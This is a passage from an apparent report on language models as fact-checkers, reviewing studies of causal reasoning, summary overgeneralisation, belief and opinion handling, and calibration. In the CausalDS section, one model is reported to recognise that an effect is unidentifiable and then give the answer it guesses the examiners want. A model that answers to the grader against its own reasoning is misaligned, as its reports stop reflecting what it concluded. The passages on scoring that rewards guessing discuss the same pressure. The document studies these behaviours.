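| Answers and written argument | 89% | 69% | 86% |
| Argument gradually removed | 90% | 76% | 85% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores in the first two rows to reliance on familiar wording. This explanation would be more convincing if the version trained only on answers had scored well below 50%, since copying would produce a score that low. It scored about the same as the untrained model, so the simpler explanation is that it learned very little from the answers.

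A second experiment is better evidence that irrelevant words affect a model's verdicts. The researchers put the same unrelated passage before the causal argument in every training example. The passage did not change the causal relationships, so the verdicts should have stayed the same. Instead, accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points for the model that wrote out its argument and by 9 points for the model trained to depend on it less.

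CausalFlip gives the model no data, so the answers depend mostly on knowing how monsoons, umbrellas and traffic work. It tests whether a model can use familiar causal knowledge when the wording makes a mistake likely. It can't show whether a model could evaluate a new study, and results from a model of this size are weak evidence of how the leading models of 2026 would perform.

### Judging what the data can show

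In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) set a task much closer to a researcher's work. They generated causal systems with software, so they knew the true effects. A language model then gave the variables realistic names and wrote a story relating them, and a check compared the story with the system. The tested model received the story and a table of data. It could write and run programs to analyse the data but had no internet access. Because the systems were invented, it could not look up or remember the result.

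Some questions had no answer because the data could not identify the effect. A model received credit on these only for abstaining, and it lost credit for abstaining when the effect was identifiable. In many tasks, the table also replaced important variables with several noisy measurements, like those from poor instruments.

Twelve models each took two exams three times. The realistic exam had 100 tasks, in a mix based on real datasets and published causal diagrams. The hard exam had 200 tasks, with more difficult causal systems and much noisier measurements. The table covers tasks whose answers were either right or wrong, such as deciding whether an effect was identifiable. The error columns show shares of the tasks on which abstaining was correct or the model abstained.

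| Model | Realistic: passed | Realistic: unsupported answer | Realistic: wrongly abstained | Hard: passed | Hard: unsupported answer | Hard: wrongly abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 4% | 0% | 90.4% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 40% | 0% | 65.2% | 31% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 22% | 6% | 69.0% | 11% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 39% | 2% | 64.5% | 48% | 3% |
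| Kimi K2.6 | 76.8% | 42% | 4% | 78.5% | 18% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 48% | 4% | 83.9% | 9% | 8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 54% | 0% | 73.0% | 22% | 11% |
| K2-MoVA 36B | 72.1% | 41% | 11% | 71.7% | 20% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 48% | 0% | 85.4% | 15% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 66.7% | 64% | 2% | 64.0% | 48% | 4% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 66.5% | 53% | 6% | 57.6% | 34% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 65% | 6% | 47.4% | 45% | 20% |

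GPT-6 Astra was clearly ahead on these tasks. Small differences between the other models mean little on the realistic exam, because it had only about 34 such tasks, each worth about three points. Claude Fable 5.1's score on that exam also understates its reasoning, because Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of the tasks. Before the hard exam, the researchers removed the stories that had triggered this filter.

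On the realistic exam, the models rarely misread the causal structure of a story, drawing the correct causal diagram in 606 of 612 attempts. Most of them also answered nearly every identifiable question correctly. But they often failed to recognize when a question could not be answered, and ten of the twelve models gave an unsupported answer in more than a third of the realistic cases that tested this.

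### Claiming too much and refusing too much

In one of the stories, farmers can receive a subsidy for irrigating their land. Irrigation increases soil erosion. The soil's permeability, which nobody has measured, affects both erosion and the decision to irrigate. The question is how much irrigation changes erosion on average across all the farms.

Economists would call the subsidy an instrument, because it influences erosion only by changing how many farmers irrigate. An instrument can reveal irrigation's effect on the farms where it changes the farmer's decision. But in this story, farmers with impermeable soil never irrigate, however large the subsidy. The data therefore cannot show what irrigation would do to their land, and the average effect across all farms is not identifiable.

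Seven of the twelve models wrongly treated the average as identifiable in all three runs, while GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the subsidy was not enough to identify the average, then guessed that the examiners wanted the simpler answer because "the problem might not be that nuanced". Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the average was identifiable by assuming that the effects added up, an assumption that was not in the story.

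Across both exams, the models incorrectly classified an unidentifiable effect as identifiable 796 times. In 502 of these cases, the story centered on an instrument. The models may have learned from textbooks that instruments solve the problem of hidden confounders, without learning the method's limits.

Some of these answers would be acceptable in a research paper. Economists often use an instrumental variable and add an assumption, such as that the effect is the same for everyone, and readers can decide whether they believe it. The tasks accepted only a number or a label, so a model could not make its answer conditional on an assumption. A fact-checker can write a conditional answer, but the verdict then has to state the assumption.

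The opposite error was rarer, with 261 cases in which a model abstained although the effect was identifiable. It often happened when there was a hidden confounder but the cause worked entirely through a measured step in between. Suppose bus lanes can affect accidents only by slowing the traffic. Some unmeasured feature of a neighbourhood influences both where councils build lanes and how many accidents happen, but it has no influence on speed except through the lanes. A researcher can then work in two stages:

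1. Measure how much the lanes slow the traffic. Say it is 4 km/h.
2. Measure how accidents change with speed, comparing roads with a lane only with each other and doing the same for roads without one. Say there is one accident fewer for each 1 km/h.

If the effects are this regular, the lanes prevent 4 × 1 = 4 accidents a year on each road. Statisticians call this the front-door method. A model that stops as soon as it detects the hidden confounder will respond that the question has no answer. GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.5 did this in all three runs of one such task, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 gave a number each time.

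Leban and colleagues report an average pass rate of 40.8% on the hard exam's 30 front-door tasks. This figure exaggerates the problem because a model could not pass a task that called for a number. Abstaining counted as a failure, and giving a number moved the task to a separate score for numerical error. The range across models is still informative, from 86.7% for GPT-6 Astra to 4.2% for Gemma 4 26B.

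Even when an effect could be estimated, the models were too sure of their figures. They were asked for intervals that would contain the true effect 95% of the time, but only 39% of their 2,231 intervals did. In most of the numerical failures, the estimate was good but the interval was too narrow. GPT-6 Astra was the best at deciding what could be estimated, but because of this overconfidence it came only fourth overall on the hard exam, behind GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

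CausalDS also makes one part of fact-checking easier than it is in practice, because each story states what influences what. A real study may leave out the bypass or the change in the speed limit, so a fact-checker has to think of such confounders before asking whether the data can be used to account for them.

### When the model chooses the experiment

A researcher who can't identify an effect from existing data may be able to run an experiment. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave models a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse, whose output had dropped. Each model had 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix. The researchers had randomly assigned the effects of the system's roughly 25 controls, so general knowledge about greenhouses was of little use.

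A solution counted only if it achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and the model's explanation was mostly right. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models were below 4%.

In a separate test of 50 questions that already named the quantities to compare, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% correctly, although it almost never repaired a system in the repair test. A model that answers causal questions very well can therefore still be very poor at working out which ones to ask. The strongest models in the repair test usually found the right control but often missed the right setting or combination.

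Systems with two independent causes were especially hard. GPT-6 Astra fixed 6% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 2% and GPT-6.1 Sol fixed none. Fact-checkers rarely get to run experiments, but they face similar problems. For example, both the bus lane and a lower speed limit could have reduced accidents, and a checker who found one cause might stop looking.

### From "was associated with" to "lowers"

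A model can also turn a correlation into a cause by rewording a study's finding. A separate mistake is to make the finding sound broader than it was. Suppose a study found that "roads with bus lanes had fewer accidents" in one city. Changing this to "roads with bus lanes have fewer accidents" extends the finding to other places and times without saying that the lanes are the reason. Changing it to "the lanes reduced accidents on those roads" adds a causal claim about the original roads and period, while "bus lanes reduce accidents" both adds the cause and broadens the finding.

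Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured the first kind of change. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. A summary counted as generalised if at least one of its findings did any of the following:

- It applied to a whole category, such as "patients", without saying how many or which ones.
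- It was in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

In the main test of newer models, 20 of 100 medical abstracts already contained a generalised finding. The table shows how many more of the summaries did. Ranges cover three different prompts.

| Model | Extra generalised summaries per 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56–73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45–60 |
| DeepSeek | 26–67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 |
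| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4–19 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. They found no significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the originals, and recommend Claude for summarising research. But the evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 20 extra generalised summaries and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 21, but only ChatGPT-4.5's result was statistically significant.

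For 100 medical articles, the researchers also had summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds that a summary contained a generalised finding were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds differ from probabilities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of the experts' summaries were generalised, their odds would be 30 to 70. Multiplying these by 4.85 gives a rate of about 68% for the models, a little more than twice the experts' rate.

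Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies made the odds of a generalised summary about 1.9 times as high as simply asking for a summary did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception and overgeneralised least with that instruction. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date.

Many of these changes are mild. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats, and ChatGPT's summary said it "does not significantly increase" them. Medical journals prefer the past tense for results, so a model could fail the test just by using the present tense, as people normally do when they talk about science. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that a broader statement may be justified, but they counted it as an error because it was not in the original text.

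The study did not count how often models turned an association into a cause, but its examples show that a summary can broaden a claim with or without making it causal. DeepSeek changed a finding that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer to "is associated", which broadens the claim without adding a cause. ChatGPT-4o did both when it summarized a study of women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. The abstract said that each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk of type 2 diabetes", but the summary said that every healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". A fact-checker who relied on that summary would find support for a claim about preventing diabetes, although the original study reported only an association.

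## Can a model tell an opinion from a fact, and a belief from knowledge?

Phrases such as "she believes" and "critics say" limit what a statement asserts, just as "was associated with" limits what a study's finding claims. They also change what a checker has to check. The table shows four kinds of statement that are easy to confuse. Its examples are about QR codes, the square barcodes from Japan that phones can read.

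| Kind of statement | Example | What a fact-checker should do |
|---|---|---|
| False factual claim | "QR codes come from Britain." | Refute it and give the evidence that they come from Japan |
| Opinion | "QR codes are ugly." | Give no verdict, but check any facts offered in support |
| Report of a belief | "Anna believes that QR codes come from Britain." | Find out whether Anna believes this. If so, the report is true, and the checker can add that Anna is mistaken |
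| Statement of knowledge | "Anna knows that QR codes come from Britain." | Refute it, because nobody can know something false |

The last two examples differ by one word but need opposite verdicts. "Know" implies that what follows is true, while "believe" does not. To confirm that someone knows something, a checker has to establish that it is true and that the person didn't just make a lucky guess.

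Researchers have found that models can make two errors with a sentence like "Anna believes that QR codes come from Britain". A model may drop "Anna believes that" and repeat the rest as fact, or it may call the whole sentence false because QR codes come from Japan.

### Following a definition of "opinion"

In 2025, CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking software, included a task in which systems labelled sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. Many sentences are easy to label, but people can reasonably disagree about others. "The minister called the bus lane a disaster" contains an opinion but is also a factual report of what the minister said. "The prime minister is a dictator" could be an insult or a claim about the powers of the office. A written definition can settle such cases if the model follows it.

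*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested whether models follow the definition they are given or one they already have. The nine models included GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, and none was newer than early 2025. Most of the test used online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. Toxicity was chosen because its definition varies between datasets. A smaller check covered irony and subjectivity.

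The models first labelled the comments without a definition. The researchers then added the dataset's own definition, some labelled examples or both. These additions corrected only 34.8% of the original errors. On the irony and subjectivity data, four labelled examples corrected 45% of the errors.

Replacing the correct definition with one from another dataset changed how many comments the models labelled as toxic. Narrow definitions of hate speech, which require an attack on a group, lowered the share by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest definitions raised it by 9 to 13 points. A definition therefore changes how readily a model applies a label, but does not correct most of its mistakes on individual comments.

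The models also seem to use their own definitions. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain what makes content toxic, and measured how closely the explanation matched each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences in difficulty. The correlation for irony and subjectivity was 0.34, but it is based on only 18 combinations of model and dataset and could easily be due to chance.

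Some of the remaining errors may have been mistakes in the datasets' human labels. Average accuracy was 80.3% with no definition and 82.0% with the correct one, but one of the wrong definitions gave 82.6%, which would be strange if the labels closely followed the official definitions. The results are therefore better evidence that instructions have a limited effect than that the models were wrong each time they kept their answer. They are also weak evidence about opinions in particular, since most of the data concerned toxicity.

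### Are factual claims harder to check than opinions?

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) compared five models on 61,514 claims, in 30 languages, that professional fact-checkers had rated. The models had to answer "true", "false" or "no verdict". GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the claims into those stated as facts and those expressed as opinions. The table shows how often each model was right when it gave a verdict.

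| Model | Stated as fact | Expressed as opinion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 57% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 43% | 61% |

These figures leave out the claims on which a model gave no verdict. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43% of all claims, so it was right on only about 42% of the full set.

GPT-3.5 Turbo put 60% of the claims in the opinion group, although fact-checkers such as PolitiFact say that they do not check opinions. The label probably describes how a claim sounds, so a claim labelled an opinion can still have a right verdict. For example, "This disastrous bus lane has doubled accidents" expresses a judgement, but it also contains a figure that a checker can look up. Saju and colleagues reviewed 50 of the labels by hand and agreed with 48.

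The result therefore does not show that models handle pure opinions well. A checker who recognised a pure opinion would decline to give a verdict, but the models did not consistently use "no verdict" more often for the opinion group.

Saju and colleagues suggest that models rely on tone and plausibility, which are more useful clues when a claim is opinionated. Claims stated as facts more often require specific knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but the two groups contained different claims, which could differ in many other ways. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers adjusted for several differences, including a claim's age, its language and the fact-checkers' rating. The odds of a correct verdict were still 2.7 times as high for opinions, compared with about 2.4 times before the adjustment, so those differences do not explain the gap. A better test, which Saju and colleagues recommend,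 would present the same claim both as an opinion and as a fact. All five models are from 2024 or earlier.

### Opinions in chatbots' news answers

A chatbot that answers a question about the news has to separate what happened from what people say about it. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested this in 2025 with 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, in 14 languages. The results appear in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

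Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real searches and included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. An issue was "significant" if it could materially affect the answer, for example by misleading the reader.

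| Type of problem | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any | 45% |
| Sources | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion and fact not kept apart | 6% |

The most common problem was with sources, so the 45% can include accurate answers that had no link to a specific page. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Gemini's rate was higher mainly because 72% of its answers had a serious sourcing problem. It often credited a broadcaster by name without linking to anything the broadcaster had published. The EBU thinks the request to use the broadcaster's reporting may have encouraged this, so ordinary questions might produce fewer such errors.

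Mixing opinion with fact was much less common, at 6% to 8% for each of the four assistants. The journalists also recorded less serious cases, which bring the total to 650 answers, or 24%.

In several examples, the assistant left out whose view it was reporting. Copilot told Czech Radio that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history", which was the opinion of a politician in an interview. It told Radio-Canada that American tariffs matched those of the country's trading partners. That was the White House's explanation, and several economists had disputed it.

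Other answers attributed a view to the wrong source. In an answer to the Swedish broadcaster SVT, Gemini attributed to "critics, including SVT" the belief that Orbán's reforms had undermined democracy, although SVT had only reported the criticism. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with a finding about wildfires that came from a researcher at Imperial College London. Both answers misreport who believes what, even if the criticism of Orbán is fair and the researcher is right about the fires.

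The journalists may not have applied the same standard everywhere. The share of answers with a significant opinion problem ranged from 1% at one broadcaster to 17% at another. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, but chance alone is unlikely to produce such a wide range. Real differences between languages may explain some of it, and the EBU acknowledges that differences in how people used the rating scale probably contributed. Because each broadcaster rated its own set of answers, the study can't show how much each factor mattered. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they want AI companies to credit their work more carefully.

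There seems to be no later round of the test. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered the EBU's call in July 2026 for rules on AI and news, still quoted the 2025 figures. The BBC had run a smaller study some months before the 2025 test, and counting only the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the 2025 test, so the results are weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026.

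### KaBLE and the user's false belief

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, created a test called KaBLE to find out whether models separate facts, beliefs and knowledge. They collected 500 true sentences from ten subjects, such as history, medicine and law, and changed each one slightly to make a false version. They then put all 1,000 sentences into 13 question templates, for a total of 13,000 questions. For a sentence *p*, the templates include:

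- "Is it true that *p*?"
- "I believe that *p*. Is it true that *p*?"
- "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?"
- "James believes that *p*. Does James believe that *p*?"

The model chooses between "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". The answer to the last two questions is always "yes", whether *p* is true or false.

The figures here come from the 2024 preprint, which covers 15 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 covers 24. On average, the 15 models correctly confirmed that the user held a belief 92.1% of the time when the belief was true, but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. For example, when a user said "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and asked whether they believed it, GPT-4o replied that this could not be determined.

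The model is asked only whether the user has said they believe that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, not whether it agrees. The models often failed to acknowledge the user's belief. Some press accounts described this result as a failure to correct false beliefs, which is almost the opposite of what happened.

A belief can also be true but unfamiliar to the model. When a user said they believed that Geoffrey Hinton had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, GPT-4o failed to confirm the belief because its knowledge predated the award.

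The models did much better with other people's false beliefs, correctly confirming that the person held the belief 80.7% of the time. This is hard to explain if the models lacked the concept of a false belief, because the concept is the same whoever holds the belief. A model may be more likely to correct a user because a user who states a false belief often needs correcting.

Suzgun and colleagues also tested whether models understand that knowledge implies truth. If James knows that Mary knows that *p*, then Mary knows that *p*, so *p* must be true. Some models could confirm who knew what but did much worse when they had to conclude that *p* was true.

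Models recognised true sentences 92.1% of the time after "I know that *p*" and 85.7% of the time without such a phrase. Suzgun and colleagues see this as relying on wording rather than reasoning. A fact-checker should not accept a claim because the speaker says "I know". But KaBLE sets no correct answer for false sentences introduced by "I know", because such statements are contradictory, so the scores don't measure how often the phrase led models to accept a falsehood.

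### What happens when the wording changes

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the question about the user's own belief with 18 different expressions. The correct answer was always "yes", as in the original. They tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families.

With "believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember" and 49 with "am certain". With "seriously doubt", the models were about 14 points more accurate when the claim was false.

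The reversal makes sense if the models were judging whether the claim was true instead of whether the user doubted it. Suppose a user says "I seriously doubt that QR codes come from Japan. Do I seriously doubt that QR codes come from Japan?" QR codes do come from Japan, so a model that judges the claim incorrectly answers "no". If the claim were false, the same approach would give the correct answer, "yes".

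Small changes in the user's stated confidence also affected accuracy. The five largest models were at least 73% accurate, and usually above 90%, when the user was between "0% confident" and "80% confident". When the user was "100% confident", accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 percentage points, while accuracy on true claims hardly changed. These models could evidently recognise a person's false belief, since they did so when the person sounded less sure.

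Nguyen and Salim then used another language model to sort a sample of the models' written reasoning by approach. It classified about 43% of the responses as mainly checking whether the claim was true. On false claims, those responses were correct 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. This difference alone does not prove that checking caused the errors, because some prompts could have encouraged both.

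To test the cause, the researchers added an instruction that required, allowed or forbade fact-checking. The table shows average accuracy on false claims.

| Expression | No instruction | Must check | May check | Must not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" | 48% | 37% | 57% | 81% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33% | 25% | 39% | 62% |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57% | 36% | 59% | 82% |
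| "Seriously doubt" | 69% | 61% | 72% | 81% |

Instructions not to fact-check improved accuracy for every expression, and instructions to fact-check reduced it. For "seriously doubt", the gap was reversed, with lower accuracy on true claims than on false ones. The instruction not to check raised accuracy on those true claims from 54% to 78%, which nearly closed the gap.

The larger models scored higher on "am 80% confident", where the average was 57%. The five largest scored at least 73%, so the five smaller ones must have averaged 41% or less.

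### A missing concept or a habit of correcting?

These results seem to come mainly from models' tendency to check whatever the user says, rather than from a failure to understand what a belief is. Adding one sentence raised average accuracy on false beliefs from 48% to 81%, and one sentence could hardly teach a model what a belief is. We would also expect this tendency to produce the better results for James's beliefs and the reversal with "seriously doubt".

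But besides stopping the models from checking, the instruction may have made them more agreeable, which would also raise their scores because "yes" was always correct. Nguyen and Salim changed the order of the options, which rules out a simple preference for the first one but not a preference for "yes". They suggest adding questions such as "I believe *p*. Do I not believe *p*?", to which the correct answer is "no".

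The researchers did control for agreeableness in a separate experiment on attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier word influences the next one a model produces. In nine of the ten models, the claim received significantly more attention when the model failed to confirm a false belief. When the researchers reduced attention to the claim, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at confirming false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. Its accuracy when asked whether such claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%, so it had not simply started saying "yes" to everything. This is good evidence about Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, but weak evidence about the other nine, which showed little or no clear benefit.

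The habit of checking facts also does not explain all of these failures. Even when told not to check, the models failed to confirm about one in five false beliefs, and more than a third when the belief was introduced with "vaguely remember". Nguyen and Salim repeated only one of KaBLE's belief questions, so their results do not explain why models had trouble with the link between knowledge and truth. They also did not test any of the leading commercial models.

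The habit is useful in many conversations. Someone who says they believe knuckle-cracking causes arthritis would probably want to know that it doesn't. A chatbot can acknowledge the belief and correct it in the same reply, but a multiple-choice test gives no credit for doing both.

It causes more trouble when the task is to check whether someone holds a belief. If a newspaper reports that a senator believes vaccines cause autism, the checker needs to look at what the senator has said. A model that judges the claim about vaccines instead would call an accurate report false. Telling the model not to fact-check the content of a belief could help, but Nguyen and Salim warn that the same instruction could suppress corrections that users need.

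## Does a model know when its verdict may be wrong?

A wrong verdict does less harm if the model signals doubt. A newsroom could publish the confident verdicts quickly and have a person check the doubtful ones. This works only if the model tends to be less sure when it is wrong, so researchers compare how confident models are with how often they are right.

### Calibration and calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 70% of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence should be right.

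The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts at two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.15 |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.05 |

The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts:

error = 60/100 × 0.15 + 40/100 × 0.05 = 0.11

The model's confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average, mainly because one in five of its most confident verdicts is wrong. Real models express many levels of confidence, so researchers group similar levels together. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used ten groups of equal size.

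A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence scores don't help an editor find its mistakes. The model in the example got 74 of its 100 verdicts right. If it had assigned 74% confidence to every verdict, its calibration error would be zero, but an editor couldn't tell which verdicts to check. Conversely, a model that assigned 99% to every right verdict and 90% to every wrong one would be poorly calibrated, but an editor could use its scores to find every mistake.

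### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The first method is to use the probability that the model assigns to its verdict, such as the word "refuted". This probability can understate the model's confidence when the same answer can be worded in several ways. For example, a model asked to name the first US president may divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington". Kadavath and colleagues avoided this by having models choose between lettered options.

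The probability a reasoning model gives its verdict may show little more than that the verdict follows from the reasoning. If the model has just written "so the claim is false", "refuted" is almost certain to come next, even if the argument was weak. Some companies also do not reveal these probabilities.

When a user asks a chatbot how confident it is, the model produces a number in the same way as the rest of its text, and that number may not match the probability the model assigned to its answer.

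The third method is to ask the model the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree. If 27 of 30 answers are "refuted", the confidence is 90%. This exposes unstable guesses, but the answers are not independent evidence because they all come from one model. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it all 30 times.

### From 2022 to current models

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and calibration improved with size. But replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

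The researchers also had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, a task similar to checking a claim. The estimates helped separate right answers from wrong ones, although the models tended to find their own answers plausible. Their estimates improved after they saw several of their own attempts at the question.

Most of these models had learned only to predict text. The further training that turns such a model into a chatbot can distort its probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar problem in their own chatbots but largely fixed it by adjusting a single setting that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme.

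Models' stated confidence is much less well calibrated on harder questions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Calibration errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next had an average confidence of 94% and an error of 0.82, which implies that it answered about one question in eight correctly.

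These figures show that a high stated confidence can mean very little when a question is hard. They do not show that calibration has deteriorated since 2022, partly because the studies measured confidence differently. Kadavath and colleagues mostly read the probabilities a model assigned to its answers, while Wang and colleagues asked the model to give its confidence as a number. Also, a model that gets most of an exam wrong will have a large calibration error unless its confidence is very low.

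### Does good calibration on trivia carry over to claims?

Good calibration on one kind of question is weak evidence of good calibration on another. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to look at a trivia question and predict the probability that they would answer it correctly. On maths, coding and story-completion questions, the predictions still helped to identify which ones the models could answer, but the probabilities were often wrong. Models were also overconfident about causal effects in tests by Leban and colleagues, and when they left out the "may" in Cochrane reviews.

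Claims also pose a problem that trivia questions do not, among others, because the mix of true and false claims varies. The model in the earlier example, based on GPT-5.4 mini, recognised 93% of false claims but only 31% of true ones. In an archive where 89% of claims are false, about 92% of its "false" verdicts would be right. If half the claims were true, only 57% would be. A model that had learned from the archive to assign 92% confidence to its "false" verdicts would then be overconfident by 35 points, even though it was no worse at recognising either true or false claims.

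Errors in the reference labels can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. If 6.7% of the labels are wrong, as in *Verifying the Verifiers*, a model that is right 99% of the time and reports 99% confidence will match the labels only about 92% of the time.

It can also be unclear what a model's confidence refers to. If a model assigns 90% confidence to "not enough evidence", that figure describes the documents and may not indicate whether the claim is true. Likewise, 95% confidence that the documents refute a claim can be justified even when the documents are wrong. A developer would therefore have to measure calibration on the claims and documents that the system will actually receive.

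### Why most tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives two reasons for models' factual errors, one of them statistical. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, provided its probabilities match that text. A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything it had not memorised.

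The other reason is that most of the tests developers try to do well on give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while abstaining has no chance. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Some fact-checking tests, such as the one by DeVerna and colleagues, also score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

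Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions and setting the penalty to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering pays when this is greater than 0. Multiplying by (1 − t), which is positive, gives

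p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

p − pt − t + pt > 0

p > t

So answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the target. A target of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a target of 75% requires 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and a target of 90% requires 9.

Under this rule, poor calibration lowers a model's score. Suppose the target is 90% for the model with 100 verdicts. It withholds the 40 verdicts at 70% confidence and gives the 60 at 95%. Of those 60, 48 are right and earn a point each, while 12 are wrong and lose 9 points each, for a total of −60. If its confidence in those 60 had matched its actual accuracy of 80%, it would have withheld them too and scored 0.

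Kalai and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The right penalty for an error depends on how much harm it would do, which differs between users. The scheme treats a small slip and a dangerous falsehood alike, and there are other ways to express doubt, such as leaving out a detail or asking a question. Adding search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

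### Do penalties change what models do?

Telling a model about the penalty seems to have little effect. Wang and colleagues stated penalties of up to 100 points in their prompts, and the models still answered almost every question. Also telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing.

The researchers then made the decision for the models by applying the rule above to each model's stated confidence and counting an answer only if the confidence was high enough. The table shows the results for seven of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more. The researchers scaled the scores to allow for the size of the penalty.

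| Model | Average confidence | Calibration error | Score, model decides | Score, rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 0.58 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 0.48 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
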